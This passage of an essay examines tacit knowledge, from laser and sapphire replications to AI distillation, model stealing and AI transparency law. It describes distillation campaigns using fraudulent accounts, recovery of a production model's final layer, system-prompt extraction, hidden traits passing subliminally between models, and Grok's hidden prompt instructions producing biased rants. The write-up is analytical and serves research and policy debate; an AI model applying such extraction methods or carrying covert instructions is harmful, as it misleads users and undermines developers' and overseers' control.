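But builders also left out details that they didn't know were important. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A laser's circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long. Its inductance, which slows changes in the current, would then be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to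 the electrode, perhaps without knowing what the frame was for.

Advice could also include too much. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties, and Collins estimates that it spent perhaps six months and £2,000 trying. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

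The study can't show how much of the trouble came from secrecy and how much from tacit knowledge, because the same laboratories had both problems. Collins also acknowledges that the case is untypical, since the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the hardware. A better test of what documents can do was just starting when he wrote. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a new article that gave scale drawings, machining instructions and even part numbers, and its staff began by phoning the authors.

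### Measuring a piece of sapphire

Collins's later study followed a measurement that took about 20 years to repeat. A material's quality factor, or Q, indicates how long it rings once set vibrating. Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with that Q would take about 37 minutes to fade to half its amplitude. Before the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, or less than five minutes.

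*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team at Glasgow University finally measured a high quality factor (Q) in sapphire. In 1998 the team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't get a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the team tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

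Checkhov's methods differed from the team's in several ways:

| What the Glasgow team had done | What Checkhov did | Could a paper have explained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run | Pumped for half as long, except before a final measurement | Yes, in a sentence |
| Hung the crystal on a long suspension | Used one as short as possible | Yes; the Moscow group's book had a diagram of one, but it looked like a rough sketch |
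| Used steel piano wire | Used a particular fine Chinese silk thread | Yes |
| Used a commercial laboratory grease | Used lard, or grease from his nose or behind his ear | Partly; the book mentioned pork fat, but nobody had words for the right amount |
| Accepted a value after several runs agreed | Kept making tiny changes for days | Mostly, by giving the number of attempts |

Most of this is relational knowledge, because someone could have written it down. The exception is how to judge the grease, which one of the Glasgow physicists did by looking at the band it left on the crystal. Taber describes the craft knowledge that passes between laboratories as an example of collective tacit knowledge in Collins's later book. That fits the sapphire case badly, because Collins found that no knowledge of the deepest, language-like kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already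 shared the broad language of science.

The visits also built trust, which would have been hard to do through a paper. After watching Checkhov work, the Glasgow team trusted the Russian result enough to keep trying through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists could help strangers by reporting how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it takes now. Someone who expects to succeed in five runs may give up after ten, but not if she knows the original team needed 165.

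Contact may also not have been strictly necessary. Collins mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire. If that report is right, lacking the tacit knowledge delayed people but didn't make replication impossible.

### Forgetting how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that designers pass on in person. If design stopped and no new generation learned these skills, they say, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, even though the physics would still be in libraries.

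The history of the first atomic bomb gives this some support. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

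An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s counts against the strong claim that the skill to make a bomb has to pass from person to person. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated what would have happened, so the physicists had no personal contact with the experts. But they did get reliable answers from people who had the skill, and they never had to cast, machine or assemble anything. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a group without experienced designers might still build a crude device.

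A bomb-maker also needs more than skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money and a place to test. A country that fails to build a bomb may have lacked any of these. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions.

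The end of American nuclear testing might have shown whether the skill would fade, but the laboratories worked hard to preserve it. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, they trained a new generation using supercomputers and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers said that confidence in the weapons still ultimately rests on expert judgement. That judgement is hard to assess without setting off a bomb.

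### A faster wheel that nobody understood better

In the cases so far, the builders knew more than they told, but sometimes builders don't know how their own device works. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four theories of how the laser worked and that they contradicted each other.

An experiment published in 2019 shows how a design can improve anyway. Researchers gave students in Lille, France, a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results.

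The wheel's speed depends on two factors. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if the centre of mass is off the axle in the right direction. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels, five testing each factor, and predicted which wheel in each pair would win.

On their last try, the first students in the chains had wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and the fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7. That gain closed about 70% of the gap to the fastest possible speed, roughly 154. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, so the wheels got better while understanding didn't. The students did have some understanding, though. They hadn't been moving the weights at random, and their choices suggest some sensible hunches about how to get a quick start.

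In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Inheriting a theory about one factor improved students' answers on that factor but worsened their answers on the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels. Students whose theory was about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced ones could perform.

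A physicist can explain why having the top weight so far out makes one of the final wheels fast. But the student who built it may have put the weight there only because the previous student's wheel had it there and did well. In that case, there is no deeper design rationale for an outsider to discover from the wheel's behaviour or for the student to disclose. If pressed, the student may sincerely offer a wrong theory. A log of every wheel the chain tried would be more useful, since it would at least show what the students compared.

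### Skill and secrecy in AI development

An AI developer's advantage could likewise be a secret, a skill or a setting that works for reasons nobody understands. The study that estimated developers' "secret sauce" from 809 language models can't show which, because a one-sentence trick and ten years of experience could produce the same figure.

Some expert testers felt that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off, which is a small piece of first-hand evidence for tacit skill. Their judgement resembles Polanyi's example of recognising a face without being able to say how. But their knowledge may have been hard to state only at the time, since anyone could write a test for flattery once users had complained about it.

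xAI's statement that its trade secrets lie in its judgements about datasets is weaker evidence, because xAI made it while fighting a disclosure law. It also sits awkwardly with the company's case. If the judgement is tacit, a written description won't give much of it away. If a description would give it away, it is an ordinary secret, and the company can't also claim that nobody could write it down.

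Staff moves are hard to interpret as well. If an engineer joins a rival and the rival's models improve, she may have brought a skill, or just facts that she could have put in an email. The rival may also have bought more chips that year. Collins had the same problem in his laser study, where four of the twelve links between laboratories involved people moving. A failed attempt to repeat a published training method is just as ambiguous, since the developer may have left something out on purpose. A more informative test would give several capable teams the same code, data and computing power, but let only half of them talk to the original developers. If both groups did equally well, the files must have contained nearly everything that mattered.

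They might well do so, because a complete copy of a training program includes every setting in it, even those whose importance nobody has noticed, whereas a laser's circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire. A team could run the program without understanding it, much as a visitor could copy the metal frame around the capacitor. They would need more than the files to build a better model, because they would have to decide which settings to change. Naur's second compiler team had the code and the documents and still went wrong at this step.

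## What can be copied from outputs alone

Unlike Naur's second team, an AI company's rivals usually have neither the code nor the documents, but they can pay to use its model, record its outputs and train their own model to imitate them. If the valuable part of the model never shows in its outputs, the copies should turn out badly. Some do, but how well a copy works depends on what the copier wants and how much the outputs include.

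### How one model teaches another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier asks the teacher many questions and records the replies, then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the same reply to each question. With enough examples, the student should also reply like the teacher to questions outside the set. The copier uses only the teacher's replies, not its internal parts, so the student may compute its own replies in a completely different way.

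How much the student can learn from one question depends on what the teacher reveals. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the copier sees only the answer. Training then tries to reduce

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log q(\text{Canberra})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to a word. Now suppose the copier also sees the teacher's probabilities, which are 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and 2% for Melbourne. Training can then reduce

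$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = -\big(0.9 \log q(\text{Canberra}) + 0.08 \log q(\text{Sydney}) + 0.02 \log q(\text{Melbourne})\big)$$

From the list of probabilities, the student also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than "Tuesday". The copier could estimate the 8% by asking the same question several hundred times, but the list gives it to her at once. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports experiments in which students picked up a teacher's preference more consistently, and with less training, from its probabilities than from its text.

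Written reasoning also helps by splitting a task into steps that are each easier to learn than the whole. If the student sees only that 36 + 59 is 95, training has to find some method that gives 95. The line "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" shows the steps of one such method. It is just as useful if the teacher is like Carla, the pupil who remembered the answer and added the working afterwards. A student trained on thousands of pages like hers would learn to carry, even though Carla hadn't carried to get her answer. Distillation can therefore pass on a good method that the teacher didn't use.

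### When imitation caught mostly the style

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that small, openly available models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The text was mostly conversations that people had posted online.

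Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator wrote a confident introduction and a tidy list, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

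These mistakes were visible, and a rater who knew the subject would have caught them. The raters' verdicts left out a lot of behaviour, as average scores did for the hundred copies of BERT.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Imitators trained on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT in general would take far more, and more varied, data than anyone had collected. They also found that starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data. This supports a limited version of the objection, since most of what ChatGPT had learned from its enormous training text didn't appear in a sample of its conversations.

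### Learning from the reasoning

Copying from outputs changed when models began to write out long reasoning before they answered. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning anyone could read, along with smaller models trained on its outputs. One of these has only 1.5 billion weights, like the smallest imitators of 2023. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that this small model scores 81.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while R1 scores 91.6%. The gap is much wider on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, with scores of 32.6% and 87.1%.

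The small model also had a newer starting point than the imitators of 2023, so its score doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. A better test is to train the same starting model on different parts of R1's output. Zhang and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and a set of 10,000 problems:

| What Qwen trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
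|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| R1's answers and a short summary of its reasoning | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| R1's answers and full reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on the answers alone lowered Qwen's score on every test. Training on the full reasoning raised its JEEBench score by 15.4 points but its MATH500 score by only one, perhaps because Qwen's makers had already prepared it for such problems. Training Meta's Llama on the full reasoning raised its MATH500 score from 42.1% to 59.6% but lowered its programming score.

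A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle to learn from a stronger model's reasoning even when every step is correct.

### Reasoning that companies hide

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said it had decided not to show the raw reasoning after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues add that reasoning can reveal hidden instructions, safety policies or private information. Of these reasons, only competitive advantage depends on hidden reasoning being hard to replace.

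Zhang and colleagues had a model write plausible reasoning to fit the visible answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, then trained Qwen on the result. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 27.6% after training on the answers alone.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the model that wrote the reasoning had learned to do so from R1, and Qwen also gets 43.7% when it trains directly on R1's own reasoning. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a copier could have left out OpenAI's model. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model that wrote the reasoning learned from a much weaker model than R1. Qwen then got 31.6%, which is well above the 19.7% it got from the weaker model's own reasoning but only 3.3 points above its score with no further training. So Qwen did gain something useful from GPT-5.4 mini, but not very much.

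Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, report that a small student model scored 8.9 and 6.4 points higher on two mathematics tests when trained on reconstructed reasoning for GPT-5.6-Luna than when trained on that model's visible responses alone. They also checked how closely reconstructions resembled the originals, using models whose reasoning is public. For each problem, an AI judge compared a model's real reasoning with two reconstructions, one made from that model's own response and the other from another model's response with the same final answer. The judge preferred the first about 57–65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So a visible response contains a little information about the reasoning behind it, perhaps only in its notation or phrasing. Shen and colleagues say that neither result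 shows that they recovered the original reasoning.

Reconstructed reasoning can even be better training material than the real reasoning. When both the writer's training data and the answers came from R1, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on the reconstruction and 72.2% after training on R1's real reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to dead ends in the real reasoning, which the reconstruction leaves out. They say that a copier needn't care whether a reconstruction is accurate, as long as it teaches well. An auditor who wants to know why the model gave its answer does need an accurate reconstruction, and a student model's test scores don't measure that accuracy.

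Companies can also try to make the visible text less useful for training. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences against a student model that gives more weight to the most useful examples. This student scored roughly 50% higher than one that treated all examples alike, so tests with the second kind had made the defences look too strong. Such defences are limited because an output that helps a customer understand something will often help a student model learn it.

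### What Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects that these three broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

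The alleged campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. That focus would make sense given the 2023 experiments, in which imitation worked only when it was narrow. The campaigns would also have involved about 160 times as many exchanges as the roughly 100,000 ChatGPT outputs that had failed to improve the imitators' factual knowledge.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which amounts to asking for Carla's kind of working. Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 shows that such an account can be wrong about how Claude got the answer, but a student could still learn arithmetic from it.

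The evidence for these claims is hard to assess from outside. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but its statement doesn't include the records. It also says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish this, because it measures how much the companies asked for, not how much their models learned. Comparing models trained with and without Claude's outputs would provide much better evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

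The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the "special sauce" objection. Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could by doing the work themselves. If so, much of what makes Claude valuable is available in its replies.

### One layer of a commercial model

Outputs can also reveal some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with OpenAI's permission and for less than $20 in total. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Recovering it also revealed the models' width, the number of values in that internal state, as 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI had never published these figures but confirmed them. Carlini and colleagues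 also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but withheld the figures at OpenAI's request.

As with ReLU networks, the recovered weights match the real ones only up to changes that leave the outputs the same. The method also recovers only one layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this limit comes from what the outputs expose, not from a technique researchers have overlooked. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block this kind of recovery or make it more expensive.

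GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method kept giving 757 because the trained model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The outputs revealed how many dimensions the model uses, not how many its makers chose. Someone who took 757 for a design decision would be trying to explain a choice nobody made. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a company could deliberately mislead an outsider by padding GPT-2 Small so that it appears to be 1,024 wide.

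### Guessing the principles behind a choice

A copier who wants the makers' reasons could try to infer them from choices. In constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process, inferring principles from pairs of responses and a record of which one somebody preferred. A language model proposed principles that could explain each preference. The researchers merged similar principles, kept those that best predicted the recorded choices, and checked whether a model given the resulting list made the same choices.

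In tests on invented data, the true principles were known, so the inferred ones could be checked against them. When the choices followed three simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the inferred principles often came close to those rules.

Real human choices are harder to use as a test because language models already tend to match them, which leaves little room for improvement. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in one dataset. With principles inferred from 65 pairs, the model matched 66% of the reversed choices in new pairs, compared with 27% without principles. With 324 pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%.

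These are real improvements, but a much simpler principle should do better. A model that agrees with 27% of the choices should agree with about 73% if told to pick whichever response it would normally reject. That instruction predicts the choices well but doesn't explain why anyone would make them.

In one dataset, the principle "choose the response with a numbered list" predicted 73% of the choices to which it applied. People may like lists, or they may prefer responses with more content, which may happen to use lists more often. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may fit the choices equally well, and that they can't show that people used any of them. An experimenter could test whether the format affects the choice by presenting the same content as a list and as a paragraph, but a preference for lists might still come from a written instruction, from habit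 or from a belief that lists are easier to read.

### A preference that passed through numbers

In some experiments, the student acquired something that nobody could see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely than before to name the cat. They called this subliminal learning, and found it only when the teacher and the student shared a starting model.

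To see why the shared start might matter, suppose one dial inside a model affects both its preference for cats and how often it writes 7. Turning up the dial produces a teacher that prefers cats and writes slightly too many 7s. If a copy of the original model trains on the teacher's numbers, it can match the extra 7s by turning up the same dial, which also increases its preference for cats. In a model with different wiring, the dial for 7s may not affect that preference.

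In real models, part of the signal does seem to lie in how often particular numbers appear. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in another model family.

They also found that a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any comparison student did, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their original data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that most of the effect depends on internal patterns particular to one model, which would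 explain the drop.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it often vanished when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called LoRA, which takes less compute to train. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

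The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count the letters in words and collected its answers to ordinary instructions. A student that started from the same model and trained on these answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. In another version, the student gained 32.5 points and reached 59.8%. A comparison student didn't improve when trained on answers from a model that hadn't been taught to count letters.

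These results suggest that a company can't always tell what can be copied from its model's outputs by reading them. But a rival normally starts from its own model, so it should expect to gain little this way. The risk is greater for the company itself, because a new version of its model trained on an older version's outputs may well share that version's starting point. The company could then pass on a quirk that it never intended and can't find in the data.

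### Ability without the reasons

A copier can gain an ability, a trait or one layer of weights without learning why the makers designed the system as they did. She may not need to know, but not knowing can make more work for her. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that student models can inherit long and unnecessary reasoning from their teachers. A manufacturer copying the carrying machine might likewise reproduce the hole left by a factory peg. The original developer may know that the extra reasoning was a by-product of training, but the copier has to experiment to find out which parts she can leave out.

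A company that copies a model from its outputs may also need to keep copying. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This doesn't prove that MiniMax couldn't have made the improvement itself, since any copier would prefer to copy a better model. But knowing why a design works helps a company decide what to change next, and a company with only the outputs has to work that out or wait for the next release.

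## The dispute over publishing how AI systems are built

When rivals copy a company's model, the company may still be the only one that knows why the design works. American law helps it keep that knowledge secret, but how far the protection extends depends partly on what outsiders can work out from the product.

### What the law protects

Federal and Californian law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that at an AI company this could include training data, system prompts, research ideas and the knowledge that some method doesn't work. Even the fact that a model has reached a new capability might count.

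A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent. A patent stops everyone else from using an invention for about 20 years, and in return the inventor has to publish how it works. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and can keep it for ever, but the law protects her only against improper methods such as theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper method. A rival can buy the carrying machine, take it apart and sell her own version, unless a patent or a contract prevents it. If the law forbade this, an inventor could have something like a patent that never expired, without having to publish how the invention works.

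The special sauce objection is almost part of the legal test for a trade secret. The federal definition excludes information that others could readily work out by lawful means, so a company that claims a secret in a product on sale is also claiming that others can't easily learn it from the product.

In a trade secret case, it can matter a great deal who has to prove whether a secret could be reverse-engineered. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned a $40 million verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the jury instructions had wrongly required XP to prove that it could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets. Weld (2026) reports in *Comet Says Ax Of $40M Trade Secret Verdict Shows Circ. Split* that Comet has asked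 the Supreme Court to hear the case.

If the objection is right and a model's outputs don't show how it was built, a company that suspects a rival of using its secret will also struggle to prove it from the rival's model. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI employees, and a judge dismissed the case in June 2026. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, and ChatGPT's answers would hardly have helped xAI show that it did.

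### A prompt that a customer can extract

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical tests how the rule about reverse engineering applies to a system prompt. Pathway says it only questioned a product through its public interface, which makes it sound like a buyer taking apart a machine it has bought. But a customer of an AI service doesn't own a copy of the model and uses it through an account, usually under terms she has accepted. If she lied to get the account or broke a promise not to probe the system, a court might find her methods improper, even if the prompt was easy to extract.

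If any customer could get the prompt by typing a few requests, OpenEvidence would struggle to argue that the prompt wasn't readily available, or that the company had made reasonable efforts to protect it. Its case would be stronger if extracting the prompt took weeks of attempts to get round its safeguards. The company's best argument is therefore that the prompt can be extracted, but only with difficulty.

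### What California asks for

Outsiders don't need to extract information that the law requires a company to publish. AB 2013, the California law that xAI is challenging, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, its types, and the number of data points, which can be given as a range. Developers must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, when they collected it, whether they cleaned it and why, and whether they used synthetic data.

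The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. But as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, it doesn't require companies to publish their weights, their architecture or the full contents of their datasets. It also has no enforcement provision, so California's attorney general would have to enforce it under the state's general unfair competition law.

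xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It makes three claims under the US Constitution: that the law takes its property without compensation, since a published secret is worthless as a secret; that it forces the company to speak; and that it is too vague to follow.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) locates the secrets in the sources of its data, the amount and the methods of cleaning it. It gives the example of a developer who wants legal data. Many developers would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use the Government Publishing Office, and one might assemble a private collection of lawyers' briefs. If xAI revealed its sources, it argues, competitors would immediately go and get the ones they were missing. Consumers would gain little, because they care how a model performs, and xAI already publishes test results.

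The argument against disclosing data sources is stronger than it may look. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) calls the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". (Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI.) But the label on a jar of sauce gives little away, partly because every cook already knows about ingredients such as mustard. A rival developer may not know that an obscure archive is worth licensing, and learning this could save it months of searching.

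How much a disclosure would help depends on its detail. A description such as "legal documents from public and licensed sources" would help nobody. xAI has published a limited summary as a precaution and says this summary reveals no trade secrets, but it still fears that California will find the summary inadequate and demand more.

The argument about consumers is weaker. A diner can judge a sauce by its taste, but if she has an allergy she needs the label. Likewise, users can't tell from a model's answers whether its training data was licensed or included their medical records. Even performance is hard to judge without knowing about the data, because a high test score may only show that the model memorised answers it was trained on. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which AI researchers made this point to the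 court. xAI says that its models have consistently topped performance benchmarks, so its customers have a reason to ask whether the training data included the test questions.

A high-level summary may not answer her, though, since none of the twelve topics mentions test questions. In Whitmer and Rashkovich's most alarming example, researchers examined a dataset behind an early image generator and found images of child sexual abuse. A summary of the dataset's sources and size would probably not have revealed them either.

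### The ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but he found xAI's claim too general and abstract, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). The company had mostly described what AI developers do, but it needed to show what was distinctive about its own data.

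Anyone with a secret faces this difficulty in court, because a judge can't protect something that the owner won't describe. Courts can reduce the difficulty by keeping evidence confidential. xAI's own motion cites orders that protected AI training data in other cases.

On free speech, the judge treated the summary as commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than political speech. He wrote that "it strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this part of the case, since evidence might show that the summaries have limited use. He was more skeptical of xAI's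 argument that nobody could know what "dataset" means, because xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

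In its appeal over the training data law, xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for laws that affect speech. California is asking for a much more lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny and xAI wins, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. Supporters of the law whom Transformer interviewed thought xAI would probably lose.

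### Laws that let companies leave things out

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require companies with the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass deaths. Unlike AB 2013, both laws exempt trade secrets.

Hattingh criticised the exemptions in September 2025, when the laws were still in draft. The drafts let a developer black out whatever it thought necessary to protect its trade secrets. The developer had to give some justification, but there was no process for contesting it. New York's attorney general could have asked to see the missing text, but California's could not.

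Hattingh gives an example that is awkward for both sides. Suppose a company invents a very efficient safety test that any rival could reproduce once it knew the basic idea. The idea is a real trade secret, so the company could lawfully black out the whole procedure, and the public couldn't judge whether the test was any good. He proposes that companies should not be able to withhold trade secrets when the public needs them to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to challenge what companies remove.

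He also wants this settled early, because if today's laws lead AI companies to expect secrecy, stricter laws may be harder to pass later. In a 1984 case, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't publish pesticide data that the manufacturer Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data Monsanto had submitted when no such promise applied.

### What Grok's users could not tell

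When Grok began its rants about "white genocide" in May 2025, users couldn't tell what had caused them, or whether the person responsible had acted alone. Grok's output attributed the rants to a prompt line telling it to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". The line fits the behaviour, but that doesn't show it was the cause, because Grok, or anyone who had read the rants, could have made up a line that fitted them.

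xAI published the prompt only after the scandal. That is useful for the future, but the corrected prompt doesn't show what the earlier one said. A public record of the prompt, with every change dated, would have shown whether the line was there.

The rants were easy to notice. The AI Futures Project is more worried by an earlier episode, in which someone had told Grok not to mention Elon Musk's role in spreading misinformation. A user who asks who spreads misinformation and gets a sensible answer that omits Musk has no reason to suspect anything. A researcher might find the omission by comparing hundreds of answers with those of other models, but only if she thought to look for it. Publishing prompts is most useful for instructions like this, which can't be detected from any single answer.

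A company could also train a bias into the model and leave no sign of it in the prompt. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish their model specifications as well, but would let them redact dangerous details such as bomb-making techniques. It relies on fraud law and whistleblowers to deal with a company that publishes one specification and trains on another.

### Published rules and published reasons

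Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about a major AI safety bill, together wrote the 2024 transparency proposals from the Foundation for American Innovation. They argue that published specifications help users recognise unintended behaviour and let more people spot mistakes, and that citizens deserve to know what principles companies train powerful systems to follow. They also propose that companies announce new capabilities but keep the methods private. This doesn't match trade secret law as Hattingh describes it, because the existence of a capability could itself be a secret.

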